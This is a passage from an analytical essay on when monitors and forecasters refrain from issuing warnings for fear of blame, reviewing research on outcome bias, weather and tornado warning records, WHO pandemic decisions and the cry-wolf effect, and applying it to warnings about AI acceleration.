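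One of her readers pointed out that the people who respond to a warning may not stand to lose the same things as the person who gives it. A shepherd who would lose everything to the wolf might think the twentieth false alarm worthwhile, while neighbours who have to leave their own work each time do not. Similarly, a monitor that thinks a catastrophe would be a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay may be reporting to a minister who thinks it would be only ten times worse. The monitor would want to warn when the probability of catastrophe reaches 1%, while the minister would want to hear only above 10%. Neither is misjudging the evidence, and a published probability would serve both better than a warning.

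### Experiments on the fear of looking alarmist

Blame in this model depends on what happened, regardless of what the monitor knew when it decided. Psychologists call judging decisions this way outcome bias. If the threshold for warning is 1%, a monitor is right to warn of a 10% risk, but nine times out of ten the event won't happen, and an evaluator with outcome bias will conclude that the monitor shouldn't have warned.

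Evaluators can reasonably react to outcomes when they can't see the monitor's evidence, because they can learn a little from a false alarm about how good that evidence was, as in the models of the previous section. They are biased if they react more than the outcome justifies, or if they react at all when they already know what the monitor knew.

The most direct evidence that people expect such blame comes from *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. It reports ten studies with 5,342 participants in total.

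In Study 1, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If "millions" means two million, the vaccine would cost $100,000 per expected death prevented. American government agencies usually consider it worth spending far more than that to prevent a death, so warning was clearly justified by society's threshold.

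The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would remain anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average likelihood of warning was 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Average concern about blame was higher in the named group, at 4.12 compared with 2.90.

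People might want anonymity for reasons unrelated to false alarms, such as a dislike of publicity, so other studies compared unlikely but severe risks with likely but smaller ones. In Study 2a, 539 Americans imagined warning about a storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for the others, a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but the first warning will nearly always look like a false alarm. Participants said how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously instead of publicly.

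In Study 3, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States faced a similar choice. They considered a 1% chance that their municipality would lose $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance that it would lose $1 million, and said whether they would rather sign a newspaper article about the risk or publish it anonymously. In Study 4, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences considered warning society and the government about risks from advanced AI, such as job losses and catastrophic events. One risk was unlikely and severe and the other was likely and moderately severe, but both were equally important to prepare for.

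| Participants | What the researchers measured | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| 539 Americans | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 elected policymakers | Preference for signing the article (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

All four differences are statistically significant and in the direction the blame model predicts. The 381 Chinese participants in a version of the storm study were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the risk was likely or unlikely.

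The differences are also small. A monitor that cared only about blame would expect 99 times as much blame for warning about the 1% storm as for warning about the 99% storm, yet willingness to pay for anonymity rose by less than half a point. The policymakers leaned toward signing their names in both cases. In Study 1, even the participants who would be named were above the midpoint of the scale on average. This looks more like the monitor that gives some weight to the public's losses than the one that considers only its own.

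In Study 8, Caviola and colleagues tested whether the fear is justified. People considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the risk had not materialized than if it had, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers. The result is more worrying in that sample than it would be among students, because judges and lawyers are trained to judge conduct fairly.

All this evidence comes from imagined scenarios, in which nobody's reputation was at stake. People may be more willing to warn in a questionnaire than they would be if their careers were at risk, or less willing than they would be if a real virus were on the way. The scenarios also give participants a probability, whereas estimating it is much of a real monitor's difficulty. A monitor unsure whether the chance is 1% or 10% can settle on the lower figure without feeling that it has suppressed anything. Participants are also assured that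 decision-makers would take anonymous warnings seriously, which removes what is probably the main drawback of anonymity.

The study of AI researchers comes closest to the situation of people who monitor AI progress, but it measured worry about criticism, not whether anyone would stay silent. Its result might also reflect disagreement within machine learning about catastrophic risk from AI. Researchers might expect colleagues who think the subject distracts from more immediate harms to criticize them for raising it at all, before anyone knows whether the warning was right.

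### When audiences punish misses more

The formula F/(F + M) can lead to too many warnings as well as too few. If evaluators blame the monitor much more for misses than for false alarms, its threshold can fall below society's. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a fifth as bad as getting soaked, so people should want to hear about rain when its probability is above 20%. If they blame the forecaster 19 times as much for an unexpected downpour as for an unnecessary umbrella, a forecaster trying to minimise blame will mention rain when its probability is above 5%.

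American commercial weather forecasting is the standard example. Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that for years, when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. He attributed this to viewers, who don't mind a pleasant surprise but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told him that if its rain forecasts were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble".

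The figure of 5% matches the results of Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*. They recorded The Weather Channel's online forecasts every day for 14 months from November 2004 and compared them with rainfall in 42 American cities. The company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and rain followed 5.5% of the time. If the forecasts had been accurate, that figure would very rarely have fallen outside the range from 18.5% to 21.5%. Same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were about right.

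The bias was real, and Rose, who had worked there, attributed it to fear of the audience. But Bickel and Kim's verification study suggests that a software tool could have caused the bias at low probabilities. As Rose explained the process to them, forecasters changed a verbal description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probability directly. The software then made the smallest adjustment to the probability that would fit the new words. It counted any probability up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as much the same.

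Their data give another reason to doubt that blame was the whole cause. The company's staff rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, yet the computer's eight-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by an average of 5.2 percentage points, exactly as much as the same-day forecasts that people had edited. The editors' fear of being blamed by viewers probably doesn't explain the eight-day error, although the programmers might have had the same fear.

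The bias also changed over time. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010, including The Weather Channel's for 734 weather stations. In the warm half of the year, The Weather Channel's day-ahead forecasts were 0.6 percentage points too high on average, down from 6.4 in the earlier study. In the cool half they were 3.2 points too high, up from 1.4. Averaged over all nine days ahead, its forecasts were about one point too low. In the Southeast, rain followed a 20% forecast 17% of the time. Meanwhile, the company's website grew from about 20 million monthly users to about 41 million. Most websites were growing in those years, but the figures show no clear sign of the trouble Rose spoke of.

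Some commercial forecasters understate the chance of rain. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, followed forecasts in Oklahoma City for 14 months from January 1994. Both of the media outlets that published numerical probabilities gave too low a chance of rain, especially for several days ahead. When they forecast a 0% chance, it rained about 12% of the time. This suggests that viewers' anger about ruined picnics is not enough to make forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain.

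### Tornado warnings after Joplin

A better test would follow one organization as the penalties for its errors changed. American tornado warnings come close to providing one. The National Weather Service, the government agency that issues them, has records going back to 1986. The pressure on it changed suddenly after a tornado killed 159 people in Joplin, Missouri, on 22 May 2011.

Until then the agency had tolerated a high false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. In fiscal year 2005 its parent body, NOAA, admitted that it was missing its false-alarm target, but cited surveys in which emergency managers and the media called a higher ratio "tolerable" if it brought earlier and more accurate warnings. After 2011 the agency reversed its priorities. The last row of the table is a simpler measure from Brooks and Correia (2018), *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National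 Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. The other rows are official figures from The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm ratio | 73% | 70% |
| Official detection rate | 75% | 58% |
| Official average lead time | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Tornadoes with a warning before they formed | 70% | 53% |

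The official detection rate is the average share of each tornado's duration that a warning covered, so a late warning counts in part. The official average lead time counts a tornado without a warning as zero minutes, so it falls when forecasters miss more tornadoes, even if the remaining warnings come as early as before. Among tornadoes that had a warning in advance, Brooks and Correia found that the average lead time fell by much less, from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 in 2012–16.

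These numbers could mean that forecasters had become worse at recognizing tornadoes, or that they were demanding more evidence before they warned. Brooks and Correia tested these explanations with signal detection theory, which treats a forecaster's evidence as a score. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than storms that don't, but the scores overlap. Skill is the distance between the two groups, and the threshold is the score at which the forecaster warns. A loss of skill would mean more false alarms for the same detection rate. A higher threshold lowers both false alarms and detection. From 2012 both fell while skill hardly changed, so forecasters were demanding more evidence.

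Two comparisons support this reading. Nobody was pressing the agency to cut back its severe thunderstorm warnings, and their record shows little or no change in 2012. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia also found, in *NWS Tornado Warnings*, that detection and false alarms fell first in the agency's Central region, which includes Joplin, and only a year later elsewhere. A change in the weather is an unlikely cause. Forecasters usually raise more false alarms outside large outbreaks, and there were fewer of those outbreaks after 2011, so false alarms should have risen.

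Shorter warnings also contributed to the drop in detection. In 2012 the usual length of a warning fell from 45 minutes to 30, and a shorter warning is more likely to expire before the tornado forms. Brooks and Correia consider the higher threshold more important.

For every warning that a tornado followed, there were about 2.7 false alarms in 2011 and 2.3 in 2015. The agency gave up 17 percentage points of detection for that small reduction. The signal-detection model implies that cutting the false-alarm ratio by one point should lower detection by about two, so single-year noise and the shorter warnings probably explain part of the extra loss. The additional misses were mostly weak tornadoes, which rarely kill anyone. An emergency manager in Minnesota told The Christian Science Monitor that the small ones in his state mainly hit cornfields and forests.

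It is much less clear that forecasters raised their threshold because they feared blame. The National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment Joplin, Missouri, Tornado* (2011) praised the local forecast office, which had issued a warning for Joplin 17 minutes before the tornado touched down. But the agency's investigators were concerned about how residents responded. Most of those they interviewed had become desensitized to the city's sirens and looked for confirmation before taking shelter. The investigators wanted to reduce the perception of false alarms so that people would believe the warnings. They also recommended keeping the existing detection rate, which instead fell. Some of the false alarms came from local officials rather than the agency, since those officials controlled the sirens and also sounded them for strong winds.

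Harold Brooks, one of the researchers who measured the change, told The Christian Science Monitor that the findings from Joplin were a key reason for the new attention to false alarms. If false alarms do make people ignore later warnings, they lead to deaths as well as wasted time, so the best threshold for society is higher than it would be if they only wasted time. A forecaster who raised the threshold for that reason would be serving the public. But someone who looked only at the warnings could not tell whether the forecaster had raised it for that reason or because they were tired of complaints.

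Performance targets are a more plausible source of pressure than public anger. Federal law requires the agency to set goals for detection, lead time and false alarms. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that since fiscal year 2011 the agency had met its false-alarm goal in nine of twelve years but had consistently fallen short on detection and lead time. This pattern would make sense if managers penalized false alarms more than misses, but it would make equal sense if they sincerely believed that false alarms were the greater danger. The false-alarm target may also create little pressure by itself, since the agency failed to meet it in 2005 without much embarrassment.

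### The World Health Organization in 2009 and 2014

Blame for a false alarm is easier to document in the case of the World Health Organization (WHO). In June 2009 the WHO declared a new H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, a pandemic. Governments bought large stocks of vaccine, but the illness proved milder than many had feared and much of the vaccine went unused. A year later the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. Some critics also suggested that drug companies had influenced the decision. In 2011 an independent committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of this, but it criticized how the WHO had communicated.

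The declaration was technically correct, because the WHO defined a pandemic by how far the virus had spread, not by how severe it was. The critics treated it as a false alarm because the harm was smaller than they expected from the word "pandemic".

Five years later the WHO faced the opposite accusation. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières soon called it unprecedented. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly a thousand people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. In 2015 an independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking found the delay unjustifiable.

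The sequence fits the blame model well, in which critics raise F and the organization then waits for more evidence before its next warning, but the best evidence about what officials were thinking points to political and economic concerns instead. In March 2015 the Associated Press reported, based on internal WHO documents, that senior officials had discussed an emergency declaration in early June and worried that it might anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. A declaration would have had these effects even if everyone had agreed that it was correct. These worries are therefore reasons to avoid any alarm, true or false, and belong with the political interests that the first section distinguished from reputation.

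The delay also has explanations that don't involve fear. The WHO had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half. No earlier Ebola outbreak had killed more than about 300 people, so an honest expert in the spring of 2014 would have thought a much larger one unlikely and needed strong evidence to conclude otherwise. Memories of 2009 may well have made officials more hesitant, but the evidence for that is mainly the order of events.

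## Do people stop heeding warnings after false alarms?

After the Joplin tornado, the National Weather Service's investigators worried that false alarms were weakening the public's response to warnings. Any monitor can use the same reasoning to argue for staying silent about a doubtful danger today, so that people will listen to a more important warning later.

The argument depends on the claim that people heed warnings less after false alarms. The evidence for this is mixed, although many people treat the claim as settled. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023), for instance, says it has been shown that warnings about hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective at prompting action over time.

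### Reasonable distrust and plain tiredness

The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after a false alarm, can be reasonable. Suppose an audience doesn't know whether a monitor is good or poor. A good monitor warns before 80% of events and on 10% of the occasions when no event is coming. A poor monitor warns half the time whether or not an event is coming, so its warnings are uninformative. The audience thinks there is a 70% chance that the monitor is good. Then the monitor warns and nothing happens.

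A good monitor had a 10% chance of making this mistake and a poor one had a 50% chance. The audience's belief that the monitor is good should therefore fall to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 32%

If events follow on 10% of occasions, a warning from this monitor used to mean a 26% chance of an event, but the next one will mean only a 15% chance. The table shows how the same audience should react to some other histories.

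| What the audience has seen | Belief that the monitor is good | Chance of an event after the next warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | 26% |
| One false alarm | 32% | 15% |
| Two false alarms | 9% | 11% |
| One false alarm, then one correct warning | 43% | 18% |
| One false alarm, then three correct silences | 73% | 28% |

Correct silences are evidence that a monitor is good. A good monitor stays quiet on 90% of uneventful occasions and a poor one on only half of them, so three correct silences should more than restore the confidence lost to one false alarm. But people rarely notice correct silences, and an audience that counts only the warnings will underrate good monitors. Even if the audience were certain that the monitor was good, a warning would imply only a 47% chance of an event, so more than half of a good monitor's warnings would be false alarms.

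Whether people should act differently after a false alarm depends on how much the precaution costs relative to the harm it prevents. If it costs a hundredth of the harm, a fall from 26% to 15% shouldn't change what they do. If it costs a fifth, 26% is enough to justify acting and 15% isn't. Trust can therefore fall a long way without changing behaviour, though behaviour should change sooner when precautions are expensive.

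Warning fatigue is a fall in attention caused by the number of warnings, whether or not they were right. A correct warning should increase trust in a monitor that has raised false alarms, but it adds to fatigue just as a false alarm does. Distrust also applies to a particular source, while fatigue could reduce attention to every source that sends warnings through the same siren or inbox.

The remedies also differ, since fewer false alarms would reduce distrust, while fewer messages of any kind would reduce fatigue. A monitor worried about fatigue would usually do better to cut routine announcements than to keep quiet about a serious danger, because routine announcements are much more common.

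### Hurricane evacuations

Evacuating for a hurricane is more expensive than going down to the basement for a tornado, so evacuation is a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead.

For *Crying Wolf: Repeat Responses to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*, Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach outside grocery and discount stores, less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. About three quarters of the people approached agreed to take part. Of those interviewed, 42% said they had left for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Fran. Fewer should have left for Fran if their experience with Bertha had led residents to ignore evacuation orders.

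Most people (76%) either left for both Bertha and Fran or stayed for both. Asked about a future hurricane, 21% said they would stay. Only a few of them mentioned earlier false alarms, and far more said they thought their home was safe. Of this 21%, 81% had stayed for both storms, so the false alarms can't have reduced compliance much among them.

Fran was the stronger storm, which weakens the comparison. Perhaps 70% of residents would have left for Fran if Bertha had never happened, in which case there was a substantial cry-wolf effect even though the share who left rose from 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran. Residents' stated reasons aren't conclusive either, because people are not very good at knowing why they do things.

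In the survey, 15% to 18% of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Dow and Cutter concluded that officials had lost credibility, even though the false alarms seemed to have had little influence on evacuation. Both can be true, as the updating example shows. But Dow and Cutter interviewed people only after both storms, so they couldn't tell whether residents had trusted the governor more before Bertha.

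Bertha and Fran were also unusually forgivable false alarms, because each storm was real and anyone with a television could see that it had hit the neighbouring state. A siren that sounds when there is no danger is closer to the fable. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, Washington, which lies below a dam whose warning system has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if the alarm sounded again, she would wait to find out whether it was real. The mayor said he drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody else came. His account fits a cry-wolf effect, but it doesn't show that many people would have come the first time.

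Florida's 2004 hurricane season comes closer to testing fatigue, because hurricanes kept arriving and the warnings were largely right. *Hurricanes: People refused to leave homes* (2005) describes a University of Central Florida survey of emergency managers, some of whom thought that residents had grown weary after three hurricanes. Of those surveyed, 31% said that many residents ignored evacuation orders before Jeanne, the fourth hurricane, but the same share said so of Charley, the first. These figures reflect managers' impressions rather than counts of people leaving, and they give little sign that residents had become less willing to leave by the end of the season.

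Later research on evacuation has mostly focused on how people judge the approaching storm. Researchers surveyed more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma arrived, and again some weeks afterwards. In their initial analyses, reported on PreventionWeb, a person's own sense of risk was the best predictor of leaving. In a survey about a hypothetical hurricane, *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* found that intentions to leave depended most on whether people believed that leaving would keep them safe and that they could get hurt if they stayed. False alarms could still have a cry-wolf effect by making the next storm seem less dangerous, but these results suggest that a history of false alarms is only one influence among several, and probably not the largest.

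### Tornado deaths and false alarms

The most worrying evidence comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as each tornado's strength and how much advance warning people had. A local false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

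A major strength of the study is that it measures the harm warnings are meant to prevent. But it doesn't observe whether people ignored the warnings they heard. Some places may have more false alarms because their storms are harder to see or to track on radar, and such storms could also be deadlier for reasons unrelated to trust. A regression rules out this explanation only if it controls for every storm feature that affects both false alarms and deaths.

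Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't imply that cutting false alarms is worth a large loss of detection. After the Joplin tornado, the Weather Service accepted a much lower detection rate to reduce its false-alarm ratio by 3 percentage points. Across counties in the southeastern states, the standard deviation of the ratio is about 14 points. If it was similar in Simmons and Sutter's data, a 3-point fall would reduce deaths by roughly 2% to 5%. The additional tornadoes the agency missed may have killed very few people, but the benefit of fewer false alarms was also small.

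Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, studied what people do when they hear a tornado warning. They conducted 804 telephone interviews after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, within a few weeks of each event so that people would remember it. They compared people's answers with the official false-alarm ratio in their county over three years.

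People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to take any protective action. For every 10-point increase in the ratio, the odds of taking some protective action were 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were 39% lower. With a 10-point increase, someone who would otherwise have been equally likely to shelter or do nothing would shelter 38% of the time.

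Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false-alarm ratio and protective behaviour, but they urged caution in interpreting it. Caution is warranted because only 11% of the people in their telephone sample responded, and 31% of those who did were over 65. More importantly, each of the 17 events came from one county, so the false-alarm ratio could take at most 17 values, however many people they interviewed.

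The events also differed in ways that could affect behaviour. One was a violent tornado in Riley County, Kansas, and another was a false alarm in Denver. People are more likely to take shelter from a storm that looks terrifying, but the researchers did not list storm strength among their control variables. The three-year ratio also included the year of the event, so a false alarm both raised the county's ratio and gave its residents less reason to shelter.

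Four years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link. In four online surveys in the summer of 2016, they asked 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states whether they had taken action after receiving a tornado alert. They compared the answers with five years of official records for each person's county. Neither the county's official false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted who took action. The second result is some evidence against fatigue, although the average county had only about twelve or thirteen warnings in five years.

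The study by Lim and colleagues seems unlikely to have missed a real effect because it was too small. Trainor's team had estimated that the odds of acting fall by 18% for each 10-point rise in the false-alarm ratio. The p-values that Lim and colleagues report imply confidence intervals that exclude a fall of more than about 6%.

Differences in method might still explain the gap. Lim's team asked about alerts people might have received long before, counted collecting supplies as taking action, and studied a region where the false-alarm ratio is high almost everywhere. For about 30% of participants, every tornado warning in their county over those five years had been a false alarm. People in a county with a ratio of 100% may not behave very differently from people in a county with a ratio of 85%.

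### Why the official ratio and people's impressions can point in different directions

Both teams also asked people how common they thought false alarms were, and found that they had very little idea.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 804, by telephone | 4,162, online |
| Correlation between official and perceived frequency of false alarms | 0.08 | 0.01 in both pairs of surveys |
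| Odds of taking action, per 10 points on the official ratio | 18% lower | No significant change |
| Odds of taking action, as perceived frequency rises | No significant change | 8% higher per 10 points |

People in Lim's surveys estimated, on average, that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, while the official figure was 87% to 88%. In Trainor's surveys, about 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of their counties.

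This is a problem for the simplest account of the cry-wolf effect, in which people notice that warnings are unreliable and decide to ignore them. People can't be reacting to a false alarm ratio they don't know. As Trainor and colleagues point out, nobody tells them when a warning was false, and the Weather Service doesn't advertise each county's annual ratio.

People also define false alarms differently from the Weather Service, which counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. A resident may think a warning was justified if a violent thunderstorm takes the roof off a barn, even without a tornado. If a tornado hits a town ten miles away, the resident may consider the warning a false alarm, even if it covered both towns. When Trainor's team asked people to describe a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something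 that didn't happen, 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and 7% described a malfunction or a test of the siren.

The official ratio and the perceived one can therefore predict different things. Suppose people don't keep count of false alarms, but each one makes them a little slower to take shelter. The official ratio would then predict their behaviour and the perceived ratio wouldn't, which is the pattern Trainor's team found. The same pattern would appear if the official ratio reflected some other difference between counties, such as the kind of storms they get.

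Perceptions have the opposite weakness, because they may result from how people respond to warnings rather than cause it. Someone who takes every tornado warning seriously will take shelter more often for tornadoes that don't come, and so will remember more false alarms. This could explain why people in Lim's surveys who reported more false alarms were also slightly more likely to act. People who considered tornado alerts more accurate were also more likely to act, yet how accurate people considered the alerts was almost unrelated to how many false alarms they reported. That makes little sense if false alarms make alerts inaccurate, but it makes sense if both answers partly measure how much attention someone pays to alerts.

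Other surveys contradict this one. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke in which people who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. They also cite Ripberger and colleagues (2015), who linked false alarms to lower trust in the Weather Service and weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. Ripberger's team found the same for tornadoes that struck without a warning, so a monitor that stays silent to preserve trust will succeed only if the event doesn't happen.

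False alarms don't seem to make people angry, at least when they imagine them. Participants in Lim's surveys expected to feel much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger or contempt. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of them, so some must have agreed with both. People's predictions about themselves in a questionnaire are weak evidence of how they respond to real warnings.

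### Experiments that control the number of false alarms

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem that counties differ in many ways, because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over a series of nights whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a forecast of the overnight temperature, and some also got advice from a computer program. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $6,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%.

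Even ideal advice produces many false alarms under these conditions. According to the PR Newswire press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, a program that used the right threshold recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those (64%) were false alarms. A more cautious program caught two more freezes, but it recommended salting 56 times, and 38 of those (68%) were false alarms.

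People who received the more cautious advice trusted it less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. The researchers called this the first significant cry-wolf effect that they knew of in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, and described its size as moderate. It is a surprisingly strong reaction to a change from 64% to 68%. The cautious program's recommendations were still right 32% of the time, nearly twice as often as they needed to be to be worth following. (Participants could also see the forecast temperature, so some may have been trying to pick out the better recommendations.)

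This supports the worry about crying wolf, but in the same experiment, slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Programs with very few or very many false alarms led to worse decisions. A monitor that already warns at about the right threshold would gain little by becoming more reluctant to warn.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant went through ten imaginary seasons, starting each with 500 points, worth £5. An extreme season wiped out all 500 points unless the participant had bought protection. Before each season, participants saw a forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning attached if it was 60% or higher, and stated the most they would pay for protection. One season,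 chosen at random, determined what they earned.

For the first nine seasons, a third of the participants received accurate forecasts, a third received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and a third received forecasts that often understated it. About a quarter of the warnings in the accurate group were false alarms, compared with 58% in the group with exaggerated forecasts. In the tenth season everyone received accurate forecasts, so the researchers could compare how people with different histories reacted to the same information.

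| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many misses | 349 points | 202 points |

A history of false alarms reduced the average offer after a warning by 25 points, or 8%. That is 0.2 of the standard deviation between individuals, which researchers usually call a small effect. But false alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth about as much as more recent ones did. Misses made people offer more whether or not they received a warning, contrary to what Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected. Here, at least, failing to warn didn't lead people to disregard later warnings.

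Offers should have fallen much further than they did. In the accurate group, a warning meant a 72.5% chance of an extreme season, so protection was worth about 362 points to someone indifferent to risk. With exaggerated forecasts, the chance was only 43.5%, and protection was worth about 218 points. Someone who had worked this out would have cut their offer by about 145 points, nearly six times as much as participants did on average. Nine seasons aren't enough to work it out exactly, and participants could see a stated probability on the screen each season, but they clearly gave the forecaster the benefit of the doubt. The stated probability also affected offers more than the history of false alarms did.

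Participants with exaggerated forecasts saw about three more false alarms than those with accurate forecasts, so each extra false alarm weakened later responses by roughly 2.5%. A monitor that stays silent about a danger loses the whole response to that warning. If the effect were the same outside the laboratory, silence would preserve more than it lost only if more than about 40 equally important warnings were still to come. The true number could easily be 10 or 100, but if only a few comparable warnings remain, the cry-wolf effect would have to be far larger than this experiment suggests for silence to be the better choice.

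### Clinicians with too many messages

Most people who read reports on AI progress do so as part of their job, so doctors and nurses may be a better guide to their behavior than householders listening for a siren.

In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman and colleagues (2013) studied American health care providers in a randomized trial that compared email, fax and text message for sending public-health messages. Interviewers later phoned the providers to ask what they remembered. Each additional message per week from the local public-health agency was associated with a 41% fall in the odds of recalling what the trial's message had said. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 61%. If half of providers would otherwise have remembered the message, a 41% fall in the odds would reduce that to 37%.

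This is evidence of fatigue rather than distrust, because the result doesn't depend on whether the other messages were right. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers randomized how each provider received messages but not how many the agency sent. An agency sends more messages during an outbreak, when providers are also busier and have more to remember. Some providers may also have acted on a message and then forgotten the details, so forgetting it doesn't mean they ignored it.

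In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) analysed several years of computer records from 112 primary care clinicians, whose software reminded them about tests and treatments a patient might need. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during the same visit. It also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

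Contrary to the researchers' expectations, clinicians with more patients were no more likely to dismiss reminders, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months. Clinicians seem to have struggled when several reminders competed for their attention at once, and to have lost interest in being told what they already knew, rather than simply wearing out. The lesson for anyone who publishes warnings is to avoid repeating the same one without new evidence, which is much easier than avoiding false alarms.

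### How much of this applies to AI

Unlike storm warnings, warnings of AI acceleration are infrequent, wide in scope, slow to check and hard to obey. Each of these differences affects the argument for staying silent.

Storm warnings are frequent, so people can learn from experience how reliable they are, and a forecaster has the credibility of many future warnings to protect. A monitor of AI acceleration may issue only a handful of serious warnings, so its own messages are unlikely to tire anyone, and it has less reason to save its credibility for later. Its readers may already be tired of hearing about AI from everybody else, but the monitor can't fix that by staying quiet. Silence could still make sense if the monitor expected a later warning to be far more important and expected to have time to give it.

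Even when a monitor issues few warnings, a single false alarm can do a lot of damage. In the updating example, one false alarm reduced the audience's trust from 70% to 32%, because the audience believed that a good monitor would rarely make that mistake. The danger to a monitor's reputation comes largely from audiences that take "this might happen" to mean "this will happen". If the monitor had warned of a 1% risk and the audience had understood this, one uneventful outcome should hardly have lowered its trust, which is also why alarmists are so hard to detect.

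People in South Carolina could see what Hurricane Fran did to North Carolina, so they had evidence that the order to leave had been sensible. Such evidence from nearby helps storm forecasters, but AI monitors can't count on it. If a monitor warns that AI has doubled the speed of research and the true factor turns out to be 1.7, most of its audience will see nothing to show that the warning was nearly right rather than baseless.

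A tornado warning expires within the hour, and everyone can then see whether a tornado came. People may dispute the size of AI acceleration for years, so they might never agree on whether a warning about it was a false alarm. Those who were sceptical from the start can treat each uneventful month as proof that the monitor was wrong. Correctly staying silent did much to restore trust in the example, but an AI monitor gets no credit for this because nobody records the occasions when it could have warned and didn't.

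The difference that most favours the cautious monitor is that warnings about AI would be harder to act on. Going to the basement takes a few minutes, so people may keep doing it even when they think the siren is usually a false alarm. Slowing down AI development would cost companies and governments a great deal, so a modest loss of trust could be enough to change a minister's decision. The closest comparison in the studies of the public is hurricane evacuation, where surveys found little sign of a cry-wolf effect. But those surveys are among the weakest evidence, and an evacuation lasts days, whereas a government might have to hold back AI development for months or years because of one disputed warning.

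## Why monitors copy one another

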